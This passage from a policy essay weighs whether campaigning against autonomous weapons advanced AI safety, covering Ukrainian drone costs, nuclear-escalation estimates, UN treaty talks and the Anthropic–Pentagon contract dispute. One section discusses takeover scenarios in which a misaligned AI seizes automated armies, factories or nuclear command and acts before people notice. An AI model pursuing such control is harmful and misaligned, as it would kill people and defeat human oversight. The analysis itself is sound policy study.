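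Brovdi wants allies to send money faster, so he has a reason to make his units look cheap. Ukraine's defence ministry gives a higher average for June 2026, $3,032 for each Russian soldier killed or wounded, according to Dnes.bg's *$3032 за руски войник срещу $1487 за инфраструктура*. If one in three of those soldiers died, that is about $9,000 per death. The Ukrainian military had put its spending on drones at about $20,000 per death in 2024, so the price is falling quickly whichever recent figure is right. Killing 100,000 people would cost $92 million at Brovdi's price and $900 million at $9,000 each, and many governments could afford either sum.

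However, these figures may leave out the most important cost, which is labour. In the ministry's system, crews enter the price of the weapons they use, and Brovdi's figure seems unlikely to include everyone's wages. In the discussion under Bogosian's 2017 post, one participant remarked that anyone can already kill a person for a quarter, the price of a bullet. Another answered that the main cost of killing with a bullet is labour, and that autonomous weapons reduce it. Ukraine's drones still require a lot of labour. "For one pilot to make a kill, a whole machine must work behind him," Brovdi said in Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian drones killing Russian troops faster than Moscow can replace them*. His forces carry out 15 connected functions, including jamming, surveillance and making explosives.

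He says his units make up about 2.5 per cent of the armed forces and caused about a third of Russian losses over twelve months. But this is one army killing another, which Aguirre's definition of a weapon of mass destruction excludes. Lerner mentions early reports of a Ukrainian drone that locks on to a soldier's face and then fires. If drones like that became reliable and one person could launch them by the thousand, the labour needed would collapse as well, and Aguirre's estimate would be much closer to the truth.

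Bogosian's point about industrial scale now looks weak for states. In 2019 the defence information company Janes forecast that the world would buy about 2,000 attack drones over the next decade, and Maas and colleagues used this forecast as a sign of how hard mass production might be. In June 2026 Ukrainian forces recorded about 200,000 drone strikes, a hundred times as many. Janes was presumably counting larger military models, so its forecast may not have been wrong about those, but it was a poor guide to how many small armed drones a country at war could produce. The June total also matches the number of drones in Aguirre's attack. Even then, Brovdi said in AP's *Ukraine's push to cripple Russia in Crimea is just getting started* (2026) that factories could make enough drones but that allied money arrived too slowly. This evidence doesn't show that a terrorist group could produce drones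 on that scale.

His objection about range was partly right. Brovdi's crews work three to five kilometres behind the front, so they need drones that fly much further than a $100 micro-drone could in 2020. The extra range means that killing each person costs more than Aguirre assumed, but a hostile government could still afford to attack a city with such drones.

Evidence on defence is mixed. Mukhina (2026) reports in *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save* that shooting down one of Russia's jet-powered drones costs between $2,000 and $4 million, and that only cheap interceptor drones keep air defence affordable. So defenders can keep up if they build cheap drones, as Bogosian expected, but may run out of money if they rely on missiles. However, jet drones behave more like small cruise missiles than like a swarm hunting individuals, and Ukrainian figures don't show how many people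 in a city would get indoors in time. Soldiers at the front spread out and expect drones, whereas civilians caught in the street would be unprepared but could often reach a solid building.

### How large the catastrophe could be

Maas and colleagues count an event as a global catastrophe if it kills at least a million people across several regions of the world within a few years. They judged that drone swarms were unlikely to reach this level in the near term. The Ukrainian figures weaken their argument about production. At Aguirre's success rate, a million deaths would take two million drones, and Ukrainian forces would need about ten months to make that many strikes at their June pace. A large country at war could supply such an attack.

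Their other reasons have held up better. They thought a terrorist group could not prepare an attack on that scale unnoticed, and that a state that wanted to kill a million people would often already have nuclear weapons or other established means. They quoted the drone specialist Zachary Kallenborn, who thought swarms could match the destruction at Hiroshima and Nagasaki but not that of most larger nuclear weapons. On this evidence, the most likely very bad outcome is an attack on one city or region that kills tens or hundreds of thousands of people. That would be among the worst atrocities in history, but far smaller than the catastrophe that people working on misalignment have in mind.

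According to Maas and colleagues, Alexey Turchin, a researcher on existential risk, thought drones were unlikely ever to cause human extinction, though they might contribute to the collapse of civilisation in a long global war. Even a lesser global catastrophe would require advanced AI to arrive late, drones to become extremely cheap (Turchin suggested below $1 each), defences to lag behind, and armed forces to treat swarms as a strategic weapon. At Aguirre's prices, killing eight billion people would cost $3.2 trillion and take 16 billion drones, most of which would have to find people who were hiding.

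Turchin's condition about advanced AI matters because advanced AI, if it arrives soon, will probably become the greater danger before anyone has built a swarm large enough to threaten humanity. The case for treating drones as a global catastrophic risk is therefore strongest for people who expect advanced AI to be decades away, and those people are the least likely to be working on misalignment.

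Drones could also do lasting harm more slowly, if a government used them against its own population. Maas and colleagues list genocide and mass repression among the cases that deserve more study. One commenter on Aguirre's essay thought that a permanent worldwide dictatorship might be about as likely as some of the usual extinction scenarios. A ruler with autonomous weapons would no longer depend on soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd, so he could keep power with little popular support. Aguirre had found it unclear whether such weapons would make regimes more or less stable. The commenter added that anyone persuaded by this argument might do better to work on surveillance or global governance than on weapons.

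### The risk of escalation

Aguirre's stronger argument is about war between nuclear powers. He compared the soldiers automation might save with the people a nuclear war would kill.

Suppose that replacing soldiers with machines saves H lives in a conventional war but raises the probability of a nuclear war by d, and that a nuclear war would kill N people. Automation then causes d × N nuclear deaths on average, so it kills more people than it saves when d exceeds H / N. Aguirre put H in the tens of thousands at most and N between 1 billion and 7 billion. If H is 50,000 and N is 1 billion, automation is a net loss of life when d exceeds 0.005 percentage points, or one chance in 20,000.

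Bogosian thought automation could save many more lives than that, about 650,000 over thirty years. He assumed it would prevent a quarter of the 87,000 deaths a year in armed conflicts involving states. The table shows how many percentage points the probability of nuclear war would have to rise to cancel the benefit under each estimate.

| Deaths in a nuclear war | If automation saves 50,000 lives | If automation saves 650,000 lives |
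|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.005 | 0.065 |
| 4 billion | 0.001 | 0.016 |
| 7 billion | 0.0007 | 0.009 |

For illustration, Aguirre supposed that autonomous weapons would raise the probability of nuclear war by a tenth of its present value. The estimates he cited for the next few decades ran from 0.5 to 20 per cent, so d would be between 0.05 and 2 percentage points. At the low end of both his ranges, the expected loss is 500,000 lives, and automation would save slightly more lives than it cost if Bogosian's figure of 650,000 is right. Almost everywhere else in the ranges, it would cost far more lives than it saved.

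Bogosian himself suggested 4 billion deaths and a 10 per cent probability as middling figures. If that probability rose by a tenth, expected deaths would increase by 40 million, about sixty times his estimate of the lives saved. He thought an increase of a tenth was too pessimistic, but with his figures an increase of one six-hundredth would be enough to cancel the benefit. Later in the discussion he agreed that the risk of escalation to nuclear war seemed much more important than some of the direct effects.

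Bogosian's main defence is that d may be zero or negative. He expected clashes between machines to cause less anger and be easier to settle, because a government can accept money for a lost machine but not for a dead soldier. He also thought that armed forces would let machines make battlefield decisions only if they avoided mistakes at least as well as people do. If he is right and d is negative, a fall of 0.005 percentage points would save a further 50,000 lives. Someone who thinks it 60 per cent likely that automation raises the probability by 0.05 percentage points, and 40 per cent likely that it lowers it by the same amount, should expect 100,000 extra deaths with N at 1 billion. That is twice Aguirre's 50,000 but far below Bogosian's 650,000, though neither man had a way to measure d this precisely.

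They also disagreed about whether governments would go to war more often. Bogosian assumed that half of those who die in war are civilians, so fully robotic armies would halve the deaths in each war, and total deaths would rise only if wars became more than twice as frequent. In a paper he wrote as an undergraduate, he calculated that wars would become that frequent only if governments saw the difference between losing soldiers and losing comparable machines as more than a third of the total cost of war. He thought either outcome was possible, with robots doing more harm in foreign interventions than in wars of national defence. He added that remotely piloted weapons spare the attacker's soldiers just as well, so a ban on autonomous ones would not remove the temptation to go to war.

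Aguirre answered that attackers using autonomous weapons would be harder to identify, and would risk less money and fewer lives. Bogosian found this inconsistent, because leaders would be unlikely to see a weapon as both safe to use and likely to cause a dangerous war. But leaders can misjudge the danger. Wars often begin when a government orders a strike because it expects no losses, and the victim then guesses who did it and strikes back.

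Drone warfare in Ukraine also casts doubt on the assumption that machines save lives overall. Brovdi says that his units killed more than 50,900 Russian soldiers in the first five months of 2026. If that is accurate, one force in one war was killing people at a rate of about 122,000 a year, more than the 87,000 that Bogosian gave for all state conflicts. Cheap drones may have protected Ukrainian soldiers while killing far more Russians, and some of those Russians would have died from artillery anyway. The drones are also largely piloted. Still, H is the number of lives saved on both sides, so it could be small or negative when one side uses machines to kill the other's soldiers.

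The war offers less evidence about escalation itself. Brovdi says in Reuters' *Ukraine's drone commander wants to cut Crimea off from Russia* that his forces flew 28 times as many medium-range combat missions as a year earlier, and almost four times as many deep into Russia. Ukraine has used cheap drones to attack far inside a nuclear power without causing a nuclear war. That counts against the most alarming forecasts, but one war is too little evidence to tell whether d is zero or one percentage point, and one percentage point would be ruinous.

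If escalation is the main danger, FLI's demand for a ban is poorly suited to preventing it. Aguirre wanted to start with small anti-personnel drones. He considered weapons that attack manned tanks and bases less worrying in themselves and left many of the others to negotiation. But the runaway escalation he described involves machines fighting other machines at great speed, and rival armies would use those systems against each other's most valuable equipment. A ban on anti-personnel drones would address mass killing and assassination but leave much of the escalation risk in place. His proposed agreements on human control and proliferation would reduce that risk more, if states accepted them.

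### AI close to nuclear forces

Maas and colleagues thought that AI was much more likely to contribute to a global catastrophe through nuclear weapons than through drone swarms. Maas and colleagues described six ways in which it might happen:

- A state could let AI authorise a launch or choose nuclear targets.
- AI could speed up a conflict, or leaders could believe that it had, so that they decide in haste.
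- AI could fail in systems that nuclear forces depend on, such as electricity grids.
- AI-made disinformation could mislead the people deciding whether they are under attack.
- Attackers could use AI to break into nuclear command systems.
- Autonomous vehicles could track nuclear submarines, so that a first strike looks more likely to succeed.

The Soviet Union came closest to the first of these. Late in the Cold War it built Perimeter, a system with a small human crew, which could launch Soviet missiles semi-automatically if sensors detected a nuclear attack and the link to the Kremlin failed. Maas and colleagues found few states interested in full automation today, and expected a shortage of training images of nuclear targets to hold it back. The indirect routes worried them because governments may take them without noticing, since officials who buy AI for a power company or an intelligence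 office do not think of themselves as changing the risk of nuclear war.

Only the last of the six involves anything like an autonomous weapon, and the vehicle that follows a submarine may carry no weapon, so an autonomous-weapons treaty would miss most of the list. Outside the nuclear field too, the AI with the largest effect may not be in the weapon. Lerner thinks AI that helps armies find targets has been destructive on a much larger scale than drone combat. He says it let the Israeli military identify and strike targets in Gaza hundreds of times faster than before. If an officer approves each strike, a ban on weapons that attack without human intervention would not apply.

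In the dispute about FLI, this supports the view that military AI belongs in the catastrophic risk agenda, but weakens the case for a campaign specifically about killer robots. Campaigners could answer that the public will never march against AI in power grids, and that a debate about drones may lead officials to examine other uses of AI. That is plausible, but like the practice-case argument, it relies on indirect benefits.

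### Whether arming AI makes misalignment more dangerous

If a misaligned AI could use weapons that people had already built and connected, a ban would also reduce the risk of losing control.

Many people who worry about misalignment doubt this. One commenter on LessWrong argued that the decision to arm an AI makes no difference to whether humanity survives. If the AI uses its weapons against its operators' wishes, they will try to stop it. If they succeed, humanity has survived, though perhaps after a terrible disaster. If they can never stop it, the AI is capable enough to have obtained weapons without anyone's help. Other commenters added that even firing every nuclear weapon would probably not kill everyone, and that species usually die out because a competitor takes their land and food. An AI that fired a few missiles early might even help people by frightening governments into shutting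 down AI research.

The writer who had started the discussion replied that weapons would let an AI do great harm sooner. An AI with missiles could destroy a city in a day, while one working through money, persuasion or the environment would need months or years, during which people may notice what it is doing. Longer and larger secret operations are more likely to be discovered, so limiting the tools an AI can use gives people more time to act. The sceptics answered that secrecy might not be necessary, because an AI running a successful company could pay people to do ordinary work.

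The sceptical argument does not cover AI systems of intermediate ability. Some AI might be too weak to acquire an arsenal on its own, yet strong enough to hold off its operators if it already controlled one. The danger from such a system would depend mainly on whether people had armed it. How much this matters depends on how long AI remains at that level. If AI improves very fast, it may pass that level in weeks, and the weapons will hardly matter. If it improves slowly, there could be years in which a heavily automated army is the easiest thing for a misaligned system to seize.

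Bogosian had answered a version of this concern in 2017. He doubted that a superintelligent system would need drones, and he argued that armed forces protect their equipment better than civilians do and that a machine as good at reasoning as a soldier would be just as suspicious of strange orders. But a cheap quadcopter that recognises a target and flies at it lacks the understanding to be suspicious. And protection against intruders does little if the AI that goes wrong is the one the army itself put in charge.

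Small drones are probably also the wrong weapons to worry about in a takeover by a misaligned system. The system could not hold a country with them for long if people could jam them, hide from them and cut off their supply of batteries. Control of factories, the communications network or nuclear command would matter far more, and FLI's proposed ban on anti-personnel weapons would cover none of these.

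## The diplomatic and corporate record since 2015

Anthony Aguirre expected governments to prepare for advanced AI by first governing autonomous weapons. By November 2026 they had been discussing those weapons for more than twelve years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). That is long enough to test his argument by checking whether the talks produced any limits, and whether people, texts or ideas from them reappeared when governments began making rules for AI in general.

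### Twelve years of talks

The CCW is a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can stop a new protocol. Human Rights Watch (2024), a co-founder of the campaign against autonomous weapons, complained that a handful of military powers had repeatedly used this rule to block negotiations on a binding treaty. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles, one of which is that people must remain responsible for decisions to use a weapon.

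In November 2023 the parties gave a group of government experts up to 20 days of meetings over the next two years. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), the experts had to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". They were to draft the parts of an agreement in time for the treaty's Review Conference in November 2026, without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

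The group's Dutch chair wrote a draft and revised it from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil, speaking for 42 countries, called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 states agreed. On 5 September 2026 all 128 parties agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). They did not publish it at once, and Nicole van Rooijen, who runs the Stop Killer Robots coalition, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it. The agreement was still an achievement because the main military powers had accepted one description of these weapons. Paul Scharre had remarked in 2020 that people arguing about them often picture quite different machines.

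The Review Conference then had to decide what to do with the text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted states to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's report. Before the meeting, Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reported that the United States had proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding document. The delegates talked through the last night but did not overcome Russia's objections. Shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November, they settled for two more years of work by the experts, who are to elaborate an instrument "by consensus".

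The conference's Swiss president told reporters that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate" in the mandate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts may still recommend a binding protocol, so Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Secretary-General, though, had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Max Tegmark of FLI said states had agreed that it was "sufficient to just talk about the issue", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

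Rival powers have not accepted limits on an AI weapon, if that was the test. How much this shows about AI is less clear, because the Guardian also noted that the CCW has produced no new law regulating weapons for 30 years. That record made it a poor place to look for an early success on any subject.

### The votes in New York

Supporters of a treaty also went to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto and resolutions are not binding. The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every member state, votes each autumn, and the full Assembly usually votes again in December. CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* gives the committee's 2023 vote count. The Stop Killer Robots coalition published the next two counts in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* and *156 states support UNGA resolution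 on autonomous weapons*. The figures below list votes in favour, votes against and abstentions, in that order.

| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly | What the resolution asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | A report collecting the views of states and others |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Talks in New York open to every state |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | A finished set of elements, with a view to negotiations |
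| 2026 | 163–5–9 | Not voted by 21 November | Negotiations on rules |

Support stayed near 160 states even as the requests became more demanding, so the votes were more than routine approval of a harmless text. Human Rights Watch considered the 2024 total a record. People in effective altruism also followed the count, and one posted the news on the movement's forum under the title *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*.

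However, which countries voted no matters more than the totals. In 2023 Russia and India voted against the committee's text, and the United States neither opposed it nor abstained. By October 2026 the United States was voting no, alongside Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus. China abstained both times. It favours a binding instrument once conditions are ripe, a position the French analyst Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde described to Excélsior as a calculated ambiguity.

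The American change is a problem for the modest version of the practice-case argument. Scharre expected officials to gain experience that would help them next time. By 2025 American diplomats had a decade of that experience, but a new administration still reversed their position. Experience may make diplomats better at reaching agreements, but it does not determine whether their governments want one.

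This problem would be worse for a treaty on advanced AI. Companies in the United States and China build most of the leading systems, so an agreement among the other 190 or so countries would not bind the main developers. In the weapons case, many of the 163 states could make or buy the drones in question, so they would be giving something up.

The failed negotiation showed that a forum that works by consensus gives every rival a veto, and that governments can spend years on a definition before anyone agrees to negotiate. Diplomats already knew this before 2015. In 1996 the parties to the CCW tightened its rules on landmines without banning the mines, and dissatisfied governments negotiated the Ottawa Treaty outside it the following year, without the United States, Russia or China. Governments that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could now do the same, but the powers whose arms race Aguirre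 most wanted to prevent would probably stay out of it.

UN talks on cyber operations offer a rough comparison for how the weapons talks might have gone without a campaign. The cyber talks began in 2004 and never attracted a comparable public movement for a ban. In 2015 their government experts agreed on eleven voluntary norms. The weapons talks, where Excélsior puts the coalition pressing for a treaty at more than 300 organisations, reached their eleven voluntary principles faster, in about five years. In the seven years since, they have added a definition and a draft. Cyber operations differ from drones in many ways, and two cases are weak evidence, but the comparison gives little sign that public pressure took the great powers much further than they would have gone with each other in private.

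### What passed into other rules on AI

The weapons talks could have helped without producing a treaty if other negotiators had borrowed ideas from them. The best candidate is "meaningful human control", which the British charity Article 36 brought into the weapons debate in 2013. The idea was attractive because it required more of an army than having a soldier press a button.

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed the phrase "meaningful human control" into a general theory, which they also applied to self-driving cars. Their theory requires that a system respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and that its actions be traceable to at least one person who understands it and can answer for it. The first condition comes close to what researchers on misalignment want from an advanced system. An idea from the weapons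 debate did therefore reach a more general question about AI, though through a journal rather than a negotiation.

The case that the campaign influenced legislation is weaker. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, companies must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee, override and stop them, and can stay alert to their own tendency to trust a machine too much. These requirements resemble meaningful human control, but European lawmakers could have drawn on their own data protection law, which had restricted decisions made solely by computers since 1995. In 2017 European regulators explained that human oversight under that law must be "meaningful" and not just a token gesture. Ben Pace had the same worry about the man with the confirm button, but the regulators reached it through cases such as automated credit decisions. Lawyers and arms-control campaigners may well have found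 the same answer independently because they had the same problem.

The campaign also had a direct link to the Act through ethics guidelines that influenced it, published in 2019 by an expert group advising the European Commission. The group, whose members included FLI co-founder Jaan Tallinn, listed autonomous weapons among its critical concerns and supported the European Parliament's call for an international ban. But lawmakers excluded AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes from the Act. Its preamble gives their reason, that international law was the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force, which in effect left the subject to talks like those in Geneva.

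The other general rules on AI also leave out military uses. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention excludes matters of national defence, which have been outside the organisation's work since its founding in 1949. When the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in general in March 2024, it confined the text to the "non-military domain". It set the same limit in 2025 for its new scientific panel on AI and the accompanying dialogue between governments.

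The AI safety summits had no such clause, but the result was similar. On 1 November 2023 the First Committee in New York held its first vote on autonomous weapons. On the same day ministers from 28 countries, including the United States and China, met at Bletchley Park in England to discuss the most capable AI systems. Their declaration covered misuse of those systems and problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent", but did not mention autonomous weapons. Both meetings dealt with human control of machines, but disarmament ambassadors mostly attended the one in New York, while technology ministers attended the one at Bletchley.

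Aguirre was right that civilian bodies leave out military matters. But the record suggests that this division also keeps any experience gained in weapons talks from reaching the people who write the general rules, a difficulty he did not consider. An ambassador who has spent ten years on the definition of a weapon may not take part when governments discuss the training of advanced AI.

FLI took part in both the weapons campaign and later policy work on general-purpose AI. The British government invited it to Bletchley, and from 2021 its staff lobbied for the AI Act to cover general-purpose AI. This is some evidence that staff carried experience from one effort to the other, but the invitation has a simpler explanation. In March 2023 FLI had published a widely reported open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems, which would have made any organisation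 an obvious guest at a summit on that subject. Its staff may have learned useful things about lobbying from the weapons campaign, but it is hardly possible to separate that benefit from what they would have learned by lobbying on AI from the beginning.

Ideas have spread more easily to neighbouring military subjects. The Netherlands, which chaired the group of experts on autonomous weapons, also joined South Korea in proposing a General Assembly resolution on AI in the military domain generally. The First Committee adopted the resolution by 163 votes to 5 in 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. In September 2025 the Secretary-General told the Security Council that "humans must always retain authority over life-and-death decisions", and Stop Killer Robots promptly quoted this back to governments. Military AI in general is closer to advanced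 AI than quadcopters are, and it would include several of the nuclear dangers that Maas and colleagues described.

### A promise about nuclear launch

Great powers reached their clearest agreement on AI outside the CCW. On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Peru, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and agreed that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. They had not made such a statement together before.

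The United States and China came to a shared commitment to human control over nuclear decisions in small steps. The United States made the commitment in 2022, along with Britain and France. Biden and Xi agreed at a meeting in California in November 2023 that their officials would hold talks on AI, and the officials met in Geneva in May 2024. That month an American official publicly urged China and Russia to commit to human control too, and China did so in November.

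Here two rivals agreed on a decision that an AI system should not make, a success the weapons campaign never had. Each side had only one other party to persuade, and neither had to give up a weapon, settle a definition or inform a parliament. The promise was also very easy to make, because few states want to let a machine launch nuclear missiles. States learn little about restraint from giving up something they did not want, as with Aguirre's micro-drones.

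The statement also covers only one of the six ways Maas and colleagues thought AI might contribute to nuclear war, in which a machine authorises the launch. It does not cover AI that analyses radar data, tracks submarines or shortens the time for a decision. The leaders provided no way to check the promise, which would be hard to verify anyway because outsiders could not easily tell whether a human was making the decision or approving it as a formality.

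Several nuclear-armed governments opposed a wider discussion of AI in nuclear systems. In 2025 Mexico proposed a General Assembly resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communication systems, and the First Committee adopted it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Reaching Critical Will lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, North Korea and Israel among the opponents. All of them are acknowledged to have nuclear weapons except Israel, which does not confirm having them. Three of the six had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions, but they would not accept a discussion of the wider risks in a forum where countries without nuclear weapons have the majority.

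The campaign against autonomous weapons may have influenced the wording of the Biden–Xi statement, but the two governments could plausibly have made a nuclear commitment without it. People had worried about machines starting a nuclear war since at least the 1980s, when the Soviet Union built Perimeter, and the three Western nuclear powers had their own formula on the subject by 2022. The wording does suggest some influence. In the CCW talks American officials had avoided "human control" and preferred "human judgment over the use of force", yet the White House used the campaigners' word, "control", for nuclear weapons. Campaigners had certainly made human control of weapons a familiar idea by 2024.

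If two governments can reach a narrow understanding within a year of agreeing to talk, advocates for safe advanced AI might reasonably begin with direct talks between the United States and China. This supports the practice-case argument's general idea that states can practise on military AI, but not the use of a public campaign for a ban to do it.

### Anthropic's two limits

In 2026 human control became an issue in a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The American military already used Claude in classified systems, reportedly including during the January capture of Venezuela's leader Nicolás Maduro, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The Pentagon wanted permission to use it for "all lawful uses". Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to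 MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. In February the company refused Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's request to drop the two limits, and the talks collapsed, ending a contract that Open Magazine's *The Claude War* values at $200 million.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in February that current AI was not reliable enough to choose and attack targets on its own. He supported partly autonomous weapons such as those in Ukraine, and allowed that fully autonomous ones might prove critical for national defence. His objection would no longer apply if AI became reliable enough, unlike the moral objection behind FLI's 2018 pledge.

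The Pentagon described the limits more broadly. Emil Michael, its technology chief, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic forbids use for "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a weak source, quotes his remarks at length. Michael is a party to the dispute, but if his description is right, Anthropic was refusing considerably more than its two stated exceptions.

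The phrase "all lawful uses" connects the dispute to the failure in Geneva. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but no treaty or American statute prohibits fully autonomous weapons, so the Pentagon's wording would have allowed them. If the United States had joined a binding protocol against such weapons, their use would have been unlawful, and Anthropic could have accepted the Pentagon's phrase and still kept its limit on them. Without such a protocol, the company sought the limit in its contract.

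On 3 March Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which let him bar its products from military contracts. Officials normally reserve that label for firms linked to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued in two courts, which ruled differently.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August in a decision on the law whose definition of a supply chain risk refers to an "adversary" (TechRadar, *'Illegal and baseless'*). She found that the government had misused that law and violated the constitutional right to free speech by punishing Anthropic for its public views, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

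On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. The law in that case covers sabotage or unwanted functions introduced by "any person", and the majority held that it requires no hostile intent. The majority relied on two incidents, one in which Claude declined to help some researchers at a government agency and another in which Anthropic objected that a military operation under consideration would breach its terms. They thought it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear deaths if a model stopped following instructions during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The dissenting judge thought this law, too, required malice.

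The two courts also disagreed about motive. Lin saw retaliation for speech. The Washington majority found that the order resulted from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and had nothing to do with its advocacy on AI safety, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

The appeals court's reasoning has implications well beyond weapons. The majority held that the way Anthropic trains Claude could itself constrain military operations, even if the company had no access to the model after delivery. Aguirre's dilemma about machines that can refuse orders applies here too. Safety researchers deliberately train models to refuse some requests, and if the ruling stands, an agency can treat those refusals as a security defect. The case therefore matters to anyone who hopes developers will keep such limits in advanced AI under government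 pressure.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. The California judgment remains in force, and the Pentagon says it has stopped using Anthropic's products.

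Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business. It still raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, so as one of the world's richest AI companies it could afford to refuse. A smaller laboratory that relied on military contracts might not have been able to.

### Other laboratories

Hours after Anthropic's talks failed, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply its own models for classified work. Sam Altman, its head, said the agreement included a ban on domestic mass surveillance and a principle of human responsibility for the use of force. How much that principle restrains the Pentagon depends on its wording, because a commander can be responsible for a weapon that picks its own targets. Elon Musk's company xAI had reportedly accepted the "all lawful uses" terms a few days earlier. Musk had signed both FLI's 2015 letter and its 2018 pledge not to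 build autonomous weapons. He may see no conflict, since supplying a general model is not the same as building a weapon, but the letter and the pledge evidently did not lead him to ask for the exception Anthropic wanted.

Unlike their employers, hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic's two limits. The weapons campaign was directly involved in an earlier protest in 2018, when Google employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars in which Peter Asaro was prominent, organised a letter of support from academics. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons.

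Google's 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons is probably the campaign's clearest effect on a leading AI company, even though Google employees began the protest that led to it. Google withdrew the promise in February 2025, a year after OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses from its policies. These voluntary rules lasted until the companies wanted military business, much as critics of voluntary safety commitments for advanced AI would predict.

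### Whether the dispute belongs to the campaign's record

The supporters' case would be stronger if Anthropic had taken its limit from the campaign. The company did use the campaign's central distinction, between weapons that people direct and weapons that choose targets themselves, and by 2026 journalists could use the term "fully autonomous weapons" without much explanation. But neither MeriTalk nor Adevărul connects the dispute with the 2015 letter or the Geneva talks, and the lawyers who analysed the rulings wrote about procurement law. Reporters covering a lawsuit have little reason to trace the history of an idea, so the missing connection is only weak evidence against the campaign's influence.

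Amodei seems instead to have come to the subject by thinking about advanced AI, since he had already raised the military use of very capable AI with GiveWell's staff in 2015. If so, the influence ran in the opposite direction from the one Aguirre hoped for.

AI safety groups and arms-control groups still work side by side on the treaty. After the Review Conference, Tegmark criticised the result in the same news report as Stop Killer Robots and Lex International, a Geneva foundation that funds work on the subject. There is no sign of a comparable alliance in MeriTalk's and Adevărul's accounts of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, in which only the company and its lawyers are resisting. The two movements would have had some difficulty forming one, because arms-control campaigners want a law that binds every developer, while Anthropic wanted to go on selling to the military on its own terms.

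The dispute also bears on the complaint that campaigning over weapons uses up goodwill. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a think tank aligned with Donald Trump filed a brief supporting the Pentagon that cited Anthropic's warnings about the threats from the most capable AI. Opponents can evidently use a company's statements on catastrophic risk against it in a dispute about weapons. Oliver Habryka feared similar damage in the other direction, that people with a bad position on weapons would be trusted less on misalignment.

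Officials treated the two subjects separately, however. In May, while the lawsuits were under way, Michael described Anthropic's Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, as "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling. The Pentagon was apparently willing to talk to a company about dangerous capabilities after blacklisting it over contract terms. This is only a loose guide to how officials would treat FLI, since a supplier has products they need and a campaigning charity does not.

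## Signatures and surveys of AI researchers

The campaign against autonomous weapons may have changed what AI researchers worry about, even if it changed few rules. If it led them to worry about catastrophic risk from AI, as supporters claim, there should be some evidence of this in the statements they signed and the surveys they answered.

### Six public statements

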